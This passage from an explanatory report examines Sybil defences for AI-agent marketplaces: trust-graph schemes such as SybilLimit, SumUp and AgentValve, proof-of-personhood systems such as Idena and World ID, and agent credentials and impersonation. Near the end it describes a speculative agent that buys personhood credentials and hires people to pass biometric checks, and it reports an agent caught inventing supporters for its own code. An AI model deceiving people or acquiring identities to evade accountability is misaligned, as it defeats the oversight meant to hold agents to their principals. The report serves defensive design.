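*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, therefore replaced the long walk with about 10,000 walks of ten steps each, and compared only their last links. The simulated network had about 22 million possible last links, counting each friendship once in each direction. If walks end on all of them equally often, two honest members share a last link about 99 per cent of the time. In each of the 10,000 rounds, an attack edge gives the attacker at most ten last links among honest members where it can register a fake. Members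 also cap the number of strangers they accept through any one last link, because a few of their own walks will have strayed into the attacker's part of the network. SybilLimit admitted about ten fakes per attack edge, so the attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to match the number of honest members.

Both schemes assume that the honest network is "fast mixing", which means that where a walk ends soon stops depending on where it began. The number of steps needed should grow only with the logarithm of the number of members. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and on a network of co-authorships among computer scientists. Ten steps were enough for the social networks and 15 for the co-authorships, and SybilLimit admitted 10 to 20 Sybils per attack edge. But they first removed everyone with fewer than five links, who are the hardest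 members for a walk to reach.

They also proved that no scheme based on mixing alone can keep out every Sybil. An attacker can attach a handful of Sybils to each attack edge without noticeably slowing the network's mixing, and these Sybils then look like ordinary members with few friends.

### One false vote per attack edge

A marketplace can set a tighter limit on the damage from fake identities when users vote on a single listing. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, presents SumUp. Each vote in SumUp must travel along links of trust to a trusted vote collector, and it uses one unit of capacity on every link it crosses.

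If every link could carry only one vote, the collector's few links would soon be full. SumUp therefore starts with a number of tickets close to the number of votes it expects. The collector divides them among its links, and each member who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to members one step further out. A link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets sent along it. Links near the collector can therefore carry many votes, while links too far out to receive tickets can carry only one. An attack edge among those outer links can deliver only one false vote, however many Sybils are behind it.

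On YouTube's social network, SumUp accepted about one false vote per attack edge, compared with about 30 for SybilLimit. It also collected over 90 per cent of honest votes when fewer than 1 per cent of honest members voted. If 100 honest agents in a marketplace of 20,000 voted to remove the poisoned invoice tool, an attacker with 101 identities but only five attack edges would typically lose by about 90 votes to 5.

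The limit is an average over collectors, so an unlucky collector can receive far more false votes. Tran and colleagues simulated a collector with four links, one of them to the attacker, and the attacker outvoted 400 honest members with 800 false votes. After the collector marked these votes as bad, SumUp penalised every link on the paths they had taken, because penalising only the fake voters would have been useless. The attacker's next total fell to 97 votes, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90 per cent of the attack edges.

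Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to old votes from the news site Digg, with its founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. For about 800 popular articles, SumUp collected fewer than half of the votes. They checked 30 of these articles by hand and found no obvious sign of an attack in 15. Most of the uncollected votes came from accounts outside the well-connected part of the network, where few accounts had any followers. SumUp cannot distinguish an honest newcomer whom nobody follows from a Sybil. Five articles gave better evidence of cheating. In each, about 30 voters were linked to a single other voter, had similar usernames and had registered on the day the article appeared.

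### Limiting how much money is at risk

In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues distinguish between Sybil detection and Sybil tolerance. SybilGuard and SybilLimit are detection schemes because they use the pattern of links to decide which identities to reject. Tolerance schemes also use the history of transactions, and they limit what an attacker can gain from extra identities without having to determine which ones are fake.

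The *AgentValve* protocol (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) applies tolerance to payments between agents. It adapts Bazaar, a system for online marketplaces with a central operator, by replacing the operator with a smart contract. Each link of trust has a capacity in a single currency. To pay a seller $5, a buyer must give the contract one or more paths to the seller with a combined $5 of unused capacity. The contract pays the seller and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two payments can never rely on the same capacity. The buyer's rating then determines what happens to the reserved capacity.

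| Buyer's rating | Reserved capacity | New trust in the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Released for reuse | The buyer's direct link grows by $5 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Released for reuse | None |
| Negative | Permanently removed from every link on the route | None |

A negative rating doesn't refund the buyer. It stops the same capacity from supporting another fraud.

The cut limits losses because every route from an honest buyer to the attacker crosses it at least once, so each payment reserves at least its full value there. The total value of payments that buyers haven't yet rated and any others the contract could approve at that moment therefore can't exceed *C*(*H*, *A*). With two attack edges of $10 each, honest buyers have at most $20 at risk.

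This rule also makes it harder to use cheap jobs to win expensive ones. A seller that has read a hundred invoices for five cents each has earned $5 of capacity from its customers, far too little to receive $20,000. But the limit covers only payments made through the contract. If the invoice tool changes a bank account number and the buyer pays that $20,000 invoice by ordinary transfer, AgentValve limits only the loss on the tool's five-cent fee.

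The limit also holds over time only if buyers report every fraud before the deadline. Each reported fraud uses up capacity, so the attacker can take $20 in total unless honest agents extend more trust. If a buyer notices the fraud after the deadline, the contract has already released the capacity, and the attacker can take the same amount again. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up capacity for longer when buyers are slow to rate honest sellers.

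### Buyers who attack the network

A dishonest buyer can do a different kind of damage by sending payments through honest agents and then giving negative ratings, which destroys capacity that honest buyers need. To do this, the buyer needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest seller and rating the purchase positively.

AgentValve also limits the number of links in a path to *H*<sub>max</sub>. At least one link must lead from the attacker to an honest agent, so each dollar of the attacker's capacity can destroy at most *H*<sub>max</sub> − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. If paths can have six links, an attacker who has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $500. Zhang and colleagues show that counting the payments used in the attack lowers this to $400. The $100 isn't the attacker's true cost, because it also buys services,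 and a seller might refund it.

Some links matter much more than others. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from payments on Ethereum, removing the busiest link disconnected 12 per cent of the pairs of agent owners previously joined by a path. Removing the five busiest disconnected 30 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for five random links. A buyer can also block links without destroying them by repeatedly paying and then withholding its rating until the deadline. Shorter paths reduce the effect, but Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution to future work.

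### Tests, costs and trusted roots

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve's limit on losses by adding up to 10,000 Sybils to parts of the Ethereum network and to artificial networks. With AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simple rules based on public ratings, it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils, to 10,000 times as much. The proof already guarantees AgentValve's result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

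Approving a payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, depending on the network's fees. At the same prices, a path of eight links would cost $0.11 to $0.56. A positive rating would add $0.015 to $0.075. Direct links should be common, since 87 per cent of the payments in the Ethereum data went to somebody the payer had paid before. But even the cheapest approval would add 80 per cent to the price of a five-cent job. A blockchain with lower fees, such as Base, would suit small payments better.

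The proof also depends on a set of "TrustRoots", participants that everyone assumes to be honest. When the network starts, all trust comes from them. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee for an equal amount of capacity from a root, and a new buyer can make its first purchase through a root. A seller who pays $10 and then cheats buyers out of $10 only breaks even, however many names it uses. It makes a profit if the buyers miss the deadline and it can cheat again.

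Somebody has to choose the roots, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A dishonest root could give its accomplices capacity for free, and new buyers who made their first purchases through it could lose money even though no honest participant had ever trusted the sellers. The system also assumes that the blockchain is secure. It needs somebody to close unrated payments but does not specify how they would be rewarded.

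### Do real networks have the right shape?

Detection works best if honest members form one well-connected group. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, ran SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer on an artificial network of two 256-member communities with few links between them. All four schemes ranked the trusted member's own community first, but their rankings had little else in common. Honest sellers in one community can therefore look much like Sybils to a buyer in the other. An attacker can also gain a great deal from a few links to well-chosen members.

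Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK*, found that real social networks look more like loosely joined communities than one uniform group. They measured this by conductance, which is the share of the most isolated large group's links that lead outside it. In their simulated attack, the attacker copies the entire honest network, as in Cheng and Friedman's proof, and requests as many links to honest members as those members have with each other.

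| Network | Conductance before the attack | If members accept 1% of requests | If members accept 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Epinions, a review site | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Co-authors in DBLP | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.053 |

If members accept 1 per cent of requests, conductance falls sharply, which makes the attack visible. If they accept 10 per cent, conductance is no lower than before the attack. The attack at 10 per cent is very large, with 81,434 attack edges and 63,392 honest Facebook users. But an honest network with a conductance of 0.02 already contains a large group with only about 2 per cent of its links leading out, which is the pattern that detection is meant to flag.

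SybilGuard was designed for networks of friends who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack, such as colleagues or relatives. Friendster links were much weaker, and people on social networks often accept requests from strangers. On Renren, a Chinese social network, many fake accounts linked directly to large numbers of real users, so there was no narrow bottleneck between fake and real accounts to find. If every Sybil has several links to real users (attack edges), even a limit of one Sybil per attack edge excludes no Sybils.

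Alvisi and colleagues recommend less ambitious goals. A member can rank others by how well random walks from its own position reach them, and accept only as many as it needs. For example, a buyer who needs 50 reliable sellers doesn't have to classify 100,000 strangers. They also suggest simple checks to catch crude fakes before the random walks begin.

Separate communities do less harm to AgentValve because its limit on losses holds for a network of any shape, but a shortage of links makes the contract reject honest payments. Links to strangers are still dangerous, since each positive rating for a dishonest seller increases the amount at risk.

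### Where would agents get their links?

A new agent has no friends or customers to link it to others, but payments could create links as it works. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Ethereum data from 29 January to 2 August 2026. They started with 9,163 owners of agents registered under ERC-8004 and kept only payments from one owner to another. This left 1,055 owners with 1,628 links between them and payments totalling about $420,000.

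The network was split into 137 separate pieces, and a path existed for only 1.8 per cent of ordered pairs of owners. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 such pairs with payments of about $12 or less. With no limits on the length or number of paths, 44 per cent of the payments failed for lack of capacity. With up to eight paths of ten links each, half failed. At that rate, fewer than one ordered pair in a hundred could trade without a trusted root. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every tested payment succeeded under the same settings, so a busier market might not have this problem.

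These links also tend to overstate trust. Zhang and colleagues treated every payment as a purchase that satisfied the buyer, but some may have been transfers between wallets that belonged to the same person. The network has one point for each wallet, so an operator with 20 wallets would appear as 20 owners.

Attack edges could also be easier to get when links come from payments instead of friendships. Making a friend takes a person time, while an agent could do small, honest jobs for thousands of buyers in a day and earn a link from each. Schemes that count attack edges, such as SybilLimit, would then offer little protection. AgentValve counts money, so a thousand five-cent jobs earn $50 of capacity whether they come from one buyer or a thousand.

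Agents could instead inherit links from their principals, such as contracts between companies. All 300 of the logistics company's agents would then share its links, and starting another would bring no extra trust. A new agent would also have links from its first day. But somebody would have to establish which principal each agent acts for, and a principal with several shell companies could still pose as several traders. The tests of SybilLimit and SumUp used friendships, co-authorships and online followers, which are weak evidence of how links between companies would be arranged. Companies may also want to keep their suppliers secret. SybilLimit could partly allow this, since each member needs to know only its own neighbours, whereas AgentValve records every link on a public blockchain.

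## Can agents be tied to unique human beings?

A trader can set up several shell companies and start thousands of agents, but has only one body. Proof of personhood relies on this limit to give each human being at most one credential, ideally without revealing who the person is, so that a network can count people instead of keys. Such a credential could also serve as the once-only name that Friedman and Resnick recommended as a defense against whitewashing. Existing schemes are fairly good at keeping one person from enrolling twice, but much worse at keeping people from renting their credentials to others.

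### One credential per person

In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties". People gather at a venue, the organisers close the entrances at a fixed time, and everyone inside gets one token on the way out. Nobody has to show a passport. Several cities can hold parties at the same moment, so that nobody can attend two. This comes close to Douceur's conditions, since everyone takes the test at once and can be in only one place. In 2017, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Personhood* that a cryptocurrency could run on such tokens instead of computing power or stake, with an equal say for every holder. The organisers are the weak point, because a corrupt group could hand out extra tokens. Encointer, a later project, sends people to small meetings at randomly chosen places, where they confirm one another's presence.

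Other schemes rely on acquaintances. BrightID is a network of people who confirm that they know each other. To reach its "Bitu" level, a newcomer needs enough members of that level to vouch for them, according to Autonomys' *Introduction to Proof-of-Personhood*. To join Proof of Humanity, a person submits a video and a deposit, and one verified member vouches for them. Any verified member then has several days to challenge the entry, and wins the deposit if an online court called Kleros finds that the entry breaks the rules. The video gives challengers something to check, which Douceur's colluding vouchers did not have to provide. But to catch a duplicate, a challenger has to notice the same face twice among thousands, and an applicant using deepfakes can show a new face each time.

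Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tests all its members at once. Every one to three weeks, they get two minutes to solve six picture puzzles made by other members. Each puzzle shows a set of photos in two orders, only one of which tells a story. A few quick people may manage two accounts, or very rarely three. Bots failed to create accounts up to May 2022. Idena later added noise to the pictures to hinder image recognition, but the puzzles may no longer stop the best models.

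World ID, from a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises. Software turns each picture into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. A match means the person has probably enrolled before.

Governments and other institutions could also issue credentials to people they already know. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes this without requiring biometrics, and allows for both local and global schemes. But a person with credentials from three issuers could pass as three people on a site that accepts all three. The site could accept only one issuer, but that issuer could then shut people out. Or the issuers could compare their lists, though people would lose some privacy.

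### Counting people without identifying them

A site can detect that a member has voted twice without identifying that member. Suppose Ben, a sole trader, wants his agent to vote on the poisoned invoice tool.

1. Ben's phone picks a long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret. It sends the issuer only a hash of the number, *H*(*s*).
2. The issuer checks that Ben hasn't enrolled before and adds *H*(*s*) to a public list.
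3. The marketplace publishes a label for the vote, *m*. Ben's phone hashes his secret together with the label to get a tag, *t* = *H*(*s*, *m*).
4. The phone sends the vote, the tag and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the sender knows a number whose hash is on the list and which gives *t* when hashed with *m*.
5. The marketplace checks the proof and searches for *t* among the tags it has already received. If *t* is new, it counts the vote.

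If Ben votes again, his phone has to produce the same tag, and the marketplace rejects it. Another site uses a different label and gets a different tag. Nobody can connect the two tags without knowing *s*, including the issuer, which has only *H*(*s*). The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* requires this even if issuers and sites collude. The secret has to be long and random. If it were a passport number, anyone could hash every possible passport number and look for a match.

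If the marketplace uses a new label for each vote, it can't tell how the same person voted on different occasions, but it also can't recognise a cheat and keep the cheat out. One permanent label lets it do both, but the ban applies only to that marketplace, and an expelled seller gets a fresh tag at the next one. If the issuer lets Ben replace his secret after he loses his phone, all his tags change, so an expelled seller could claim to have lost a phone and come back with a clean record. The issuer can limit how often people replace their secrets, but a strict limit would hurt people who really have lost their phones.

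*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives such systems a formal foundation built on two types of credential. An authority issues a personhood credential, which attests that its holder is unique and can include attributes such as age. People also issue relationship credentials to one another to record real dealings. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* suggests companies, universities and communities as authorities, each of which would confirm uniqueness only among its own members.

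Choudhuri and colleagues define security using "ideal functionalities", which are imaginary parties that do a job exactly as specified. Here the job is to prevent Sybils, confirm that a real person is present and stop anyone from linking a person's activity in different contexts. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do nothing to it that would be impossible against the imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues construct efficient protocols that meet this standard by combining the two credentials with zero-knowledge proofs.

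These guarantees apply only after a trusted authority has issued the credentials. Cryptography cannot prove that the authority never enrolled the same person twice, or that the person who enrolled is the one now using the phone.

### When a newcomer's iris matches a stranger's

Iris checks can also fail in the other direction, by rejecting somebody who has never enrolled. Suppose *N* people have enrolled, and the codes of two different people match by mistake with probability *e*. A newcomer avoids a mistaken match with any one member with probability 1 − *e*, and with all of them with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of a wrongful rejection is therefore

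1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is close to *Ne* as long as *Ne* is small. In March 2026, World reported nearly 18 million verified people. If *e* were one in a billion (a round number for illustration, not a measurement of the Orb), the system would reject about 1.8 per cent of honest newcomers.

| People enrolled | Wrongful rejections if *e* is one in a billion | Wrongful rejections if *e* is one in a trillion |
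|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 0.8% |

A system with an error rate of one in a billion per comparison would have turned away about 160,000 honest people by the time it had 18 million members. To enrol the whole world and reject only 1 per cent of the last arrivals, it would need an error rate of about one in 800 billion. Critics doubt that faces differ enough for a check on this scale. If the error rate were one in a million, a newcomer to a network of 18 million would match 18 strangers on average.

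The formula assumes that every comparison has the same, independent chance of error. In practice, some people's codes may resemble others' unusually often, and a second scan wouldn't help them.

Designers can lower *e* by requiring a closer match, but the system will miss more people who have enrolled before. If it misses 1 per cent of them, an attacker who sends 1,000 enrolled people back for a second scan gets about ten extra credentials. An appeals process could correct wrongful rejections, but people trying to enrol twice would also appeal.

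### Idena's rented people

A network can enrol everybody exactly once and still end up with many accounts under one person's control. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how this happened on Idena between August 2019 and May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its currency, so they had an interest in the paper's conclusions. But its main measurements come from public blockchain records, which others can check.

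Idena paid every verified account a share of newly issued coins. It also made accounts hard to sell by locking up 20 per cent of each account's rewards. Anybody with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked rewards, which destroyed the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the rewards as well.

Operators got around Idena's puzzles by paying people to solve them, often through modified software that hid the account key from the solvers. The operators kept control of the accounts. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena about more than 500 people who were willing to solve puzzles for pay or recruit others to do so.

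An account earned between $1.60 and $98 per round, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that a round took about 15 minutes, so the work brought in at least $6.40 an hour, with a median of $56. They put median wages at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. Elsewhere they give the time as 30 minutes, which would halve the hourly earnings but still leave them above those wages. It is unclear how much of the money reached the people who solved the puzzles. Idena put watermarks on the puzzle pages to alert the solvers to what was going on, but this had little effect.

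In March 2021, Idena let accounts join official pools, hoping to bring these arrangements into the open. Each account had previously needed its own node, a computer that helps run the blockchain, but a pool needed only one. A pool of *a* accounts therefore saved (*a* − 1)*n*, where *n* is the cost of a node. Pools became more visible but also more profitable. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent of the network.

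Ohlhaver and colleagues looked for evidence that an outsider held the members' keys in all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. One sign was that different accounts carried out the same transaction at the same moment or in quick succession. Another was that members passed all their earnings to the operator, even those from before they joined the pool. With minor exceptions, all the pools showed both signs. The researchers treated pools that sent money to one another as having the same operator, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities.

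In May 2022, these 23 entities made up less than 0.6 per cent of the separate parties on Idena but controlled at least 40 per cent of its accounts and the distribution of about 48 per cent of its rewards. Three of them had 19 per cent of the accounts. The true share under outside control was probably higher, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts each, which together held 21.5 per cent of all accounts.

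The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong. The claim that most members were "puppets" who didn't understand the arrangement is less certain, because it rests partly on the absence of complaints and of advertising for key-keeping services. Some members may have understood it and preferred to leave the technical work to somebody else. Operators with about 14 per cent of the accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests, and one in Egypt shared images of children taking part. An operator can control an account's vote whether its member is willing or deceived.

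Idena's votes were less concentrated than its money. Each node had one vote, so a pool that merged 500 accounts into one node to save money had only one vote. Accounts outside the pools made up 27 per cent of the network in May 2022 but had about 89 per cent of the votes, which they used to change the rules. Pool operators had given up their votes because they wanted the rewards, but an attacker who wanted votes would have kept the accounts separate, as operators did before 2021 by running a server for each one.

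Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that people in China were selling World ID credentials outright from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30. At that price, the 11 false votes that could save the poisoned invoice tool would cost $330, compared with $1.10 for British phone checks. That wouldn't deter an attacker who expects to divert a $20,000 payment.

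Some measures that deter people from selling their credentials do little to stop them from renting them out. If people can cancel and replace their credentials, a buyer risks the seller doing so, but a hired person with regular pay has no reason to. Frequent checks don't help either, because the hired person is available to pass them. World has considered checking the user's face on their own phone, but admits in its white paper that it can't be sure the phone is running the right software. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that World ID's guarantee holds only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credential or have an automated agent generate it. It adds that proof of personhood controls who gets in, but not how much influence one party gains afterwards.

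### Lending a credential to an agent

World also has a product for lending credentials to software, AgentKit, which it launched in a test version on 17 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes the steps. A person verifies at an Orb once, then registers a wallet in AgentBook, a smart contract on World's blockchain. Before each request, the agent uses the wallet's key to sign a message that names the web address and soon expires, so someone who intercepts it can't use it at another address or much later. The service checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

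Services can then set limits per person instead of per agent. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes an offer of 100 free search requests a month, shared among all the agents one person backs. Once these run out, the agents pay through x402 like everybody else. If one person backed all 300 of the logistics company's agents, each agent would get one free request every three months on average. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, gives agents with a valid proof a browser that anti-bot services recognise, and gives other paying agents a standard one.

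World also used AgentKit to give out 500 hats, limited to one per person no matter how many agents that person ran. The crypto news site Unchained reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders for buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain.

These limits probably work because people gain so little by evading them. Anyone who paid $30 for a credential to get 100 free searches a month might do better to pay for the searches. A vote on whether to allow a profitable fraud would be a much harder test, because people would have more to gain by cheating.

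AgentKit is also limited to people with a World ID. Eighteen million people have one, about one in 450 worldwide, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) noted in April that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. World is spending heavily to change this. In July, it announced $52.5 million in new funding, partly to bring World ID to agents (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). In October, it launched tools for banks that include agent verification (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). Its identity app is now available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

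A valid AgentKit signature shows that somebody has the key to a registered wallet, but not that the verified person approved the request or even knows about it. That person could sell the key the day after visiting the Orb. In one respect this makes AgentKit easier to exploit than Idena, where operators had to bring their people back every few weeks. AgentKit also can't detect poisoned tools. A site could ban the person behind an agent that sold one, but it couldn't sue them because it wouldn't know who they were.

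AgentKit seems to provide less privacy than separate tags for each site. When Exa looks up a wallet in AgentBook, it gets an anonymous identifier for the person behind it, which lets it recognise that person's other agents. The register is shared, so other services that look up the same wallet would presumably get the same identifier. The services could then combine their records, and if one knew the person's name, the others could learn it.

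### Does personhood carry over to software?

An agent can't have its own proof of personhood, because anyone who copies the agent can also copy its credential. *Toward Web 4.0* raises this problem with schemes based on unique human bodies. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that valid credentials don't prove that only one instance of an agent is running, or that the agent is doing what its principal wants. Secure hardware doesn't rule out extra instances, since an operator can run the same program on many machines.

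Counting principals, as Reid and colleagues recommend, avoids the problem if each person can get only one root credential. If Ben makes ten copies of his agent, all ten produce the same tag, and the marketplace counts one vote without knowing how many copies exist. An attacker who wants 11 votes has to find 11 people. Idena shows that such people can be cheap to hire, but they still cost more than copies of a program, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

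Tying agents to unique human beings is a good solution for votes and free quotas, but it does not solve Bara's problem of separate principals who have all read the same document.

Companies don't fit the scheme well either, because counting human beings isn't the same as counting principals. If one employee backs all 300 of the logistics company's agents, the company gets one vote, and may lose it when that employee leaves. If 300 employees each back one agent, the company gets 300 votes, although a single manager may decide how to cast them.

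Making ties between agents visible also conflicts with privacy. Reid and colleagues want other agents to be able to see which agents belong to the same principal. A separate tag for each marketplace allows this within one marketplace but not between marketplaces, where a warning about a dishonest seller would be useful. A universal tag would carry the warning everywhere, along with a record of everything else the person's agents had done.

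An agent might also acquire a human identity to register as its owner. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an agent that buys personhood credentials on the grey market, hires people to pass biometric checks and registers one of these identities as its owner. The records are all in order, but nobody can arrange to meet the owner. The work is deliberately speculative and centres on an invented Ethereum standard dated 2035. Still, the agent that AISI caught in July 2026 invented supporters for its own code, and under a rule of one account per person its next step would have been to recruit real people.

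Hu and Fangting start from the fact that a blockchain doesn't detect when someone dies, so an agent with its own funds can go on trading for years after its principal's death. If it still has a registered wallet, it would continue to count as a living person's agent. Credentials that expire unless their holder renews them would limit this, but each renewal could shut out an honest person by mistake.

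### Who gets left out, and who objects?

Ford, in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), argues that systems based on identity leave people open to exclusion, theft, coercion and the loss of their identity. He would rather base digital rights on personhood alone, so that nobody needs papers to take part. Pseudonym parties fit this idea best because they require no documents or scans, but they exclude anyone who can't travel or has to work at that time. Idena's tests now begin at 15:00 UTC, which is the middle of the night in New Zealand, and blind people can't solve picture puzzles. People who don't know any members have trouble finding someone to vouch for them, and people without papers can't get government credentials.

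A network can reduce exclusion by accepting several kinds of credential, if it can tolerate counting some people more than once. It can also let people without a credential pay instead, as Exa does. This is acceptable for searches, but in a vote it would let a rich attacker buy as many votes as it could afford.

The main privacy objection is that people can't replace their irises if the data leaks. World says that it keeps a code and not the picture, unless the user chooses otherwise, and that zero-knowledge proofs let people show they are unique without sharing personal details. A thief with someone's iris data would still lack the key to their wallet, but Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that the thief might get the credential reissued by fooling an Orb. World says in its white paper that it expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs. An attacker in full control of an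 Orb might also be able to enrol people who don't exist.

Zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a credential, but regulators have mostly objected to how World collects the data. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that Kenya's High Court ruled in 2025 that World had illegally collected biometric data there in 2023. Spain ordered the deletion of all iris scans collected in the country. World has also faced suspensions or investigations in Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea. A marketplace that admitted only people with a World ID would share this legal risk, because if a regulator stopped the scans in one country, new sellers there could not join.

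## What can an agent's credentials prove?

A World ID can show that a person once enrolled, but someone buying an invoice tool also wants to know who is responsible for it, what its agent may agree to, and whether the program behind the name is still the one that earned the ratings. Sellers can offer credentials as evidence. A credential is a signed statement, so its value depends on who signed it.

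| What the credential attests | Who vouches for it | What can happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a key | The holder, by signing, and whoever publishes the link between the key and a name | An impostor trades under somebody else's name |
| The operator's legal identity | A government, or a company that checks identity papers | A cheated buyer sues a person who doesn't exist |
| Delegated authority and its limits | The principal | The agent makes deals that the real principal never approved |
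| The code or model now running | A chip maker or a mathematical proof, plus whoever published the expected code | The buyer deals with a different program |
| Past conduct | Customers, auditors or the marketplace | A bad agent gets work on a false record |

Authentication, the check that a party controls its key, cannot show that two identities belong to different principals. Suppose a buyer sends out two fresh random numbers and gets back one correctly signed with key A and the other with key B. No test of the signatures can tell whether two principals hold one key each or one principal holds both. The buyer can learn that the principals differ only from somebody who has compared them, such as an identity checker who refuses to enrol the same company twice.

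### Signed cards and signed requests

To sign an A2A agent card, the seller converts it to a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and signs the result. The buyer downloads the card and the seller's public key and checks the signature, which reveals any change made in transit to the agent's address or list of skills. But if the buyer gets the key from the same server as the card, an attacker who has taken over the server can replace both.

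A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can generate from a public key without asking a registrar. It points to a document that lists the owner's keys. To check an agent, a buyer looks up the document, sends the agent a random number and confirms that the number comes back signed with one of the listed keys. Ramil and colleagues prefer DIDs to email addresses because operators copy and retire agents at machine speed, across platforms that share no registrar; however, an attacker can generate DIDs just as quickly.

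A verifiable credential adds a statement by somebody else. For example, an auditor might sign a statement that the agent with a particular DID read 1,000 test invoices correctly. The agent stores the credential and shows it to buyers, who check the signature, the expiry date and the auditor's list of withdrawn credentials. They still have to decide whether to trust the auditor, who might be another of the seller's identities.

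Web Bot Auth applies signatures to ordinary visits to websites:

1. The company that runs an agent publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. The agent signs parts of each request, including the name of the site and an expiry time, and adds the location of the keys.
3. The site downloads the keys, checks the signature and rejects requests that have expired.

As with AgentKit, an intercepted request is of little use to a thief. But the signature identifies only the company whose domain lists the key. If that company runs agents for a million customers, those agents may all sign with the same key.

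### Agents under borrowed names

Without signatures, a site often relies on the "user agent", a line of text where any program can give any name. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent in one week of October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The visitors were testing stolen usernames and passwords, a technique called credential stuffing.

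The figures come from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. It counted about one and a half times as many visits from this attack as from all the genuine agents it saw in five industries that week. A single attacker can send as many requests as it likes, so this doesn't mean most agents are fakes.

Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker, who posed as 32 AI bots. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, reports what appears to be the same case, in which the attacker used the names of OpenAI and Claude crawlers, among others, while looking for private keys and cloud configuration files. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts over six million requests that used AI crawlers' names to search for private files. According to HUMAN Security's *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic*, attackers use such names because many organisations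 exempt well-known crawlers from traffic limits.

Impersonation seems to be much rarer on an ordinary day. According to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind*, PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation in data from the security company DataDome, but only about 2.4 per cent of the requests under its name were fraudulent.

Signed requests would have exposed the 414,210 visits if the genuine agent signed its own. But the attackers could then have dropped the borrowed name and posed as ordinary browsers. Some real agents already pose as browsers. In September, a day after a large platform launched a personal agent, unfamiliar automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. The programs logged in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, all while identifying themselves as desktop browsers. Within three weeks, they were sending 19,000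 to 32,000 requests a day.

The carrier's customers took about two weeks to install a browser update, but about 98 per cent of the unfamiliar traffic switched to the new version within 48 hours, so one operator was evidently managing all the browsers. The bills presumably belonged to many different people, though, so counting the traffic as one principal would have been as wrong as counting every browser as an independent operator.

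Behaviour can also reveal attackers who claim no name. At another company, Cequence blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days, about 82 per cent of which had looked too harmless for conventional bot scores to catch. Cequence (2026) attributes 3.09 million of the blocks to how the programs handled cookies and to their attempts to sign in without first opening a normal browsing session. An attacker could probably avoid this test by running real browsers, as the telecom agent's operator did.

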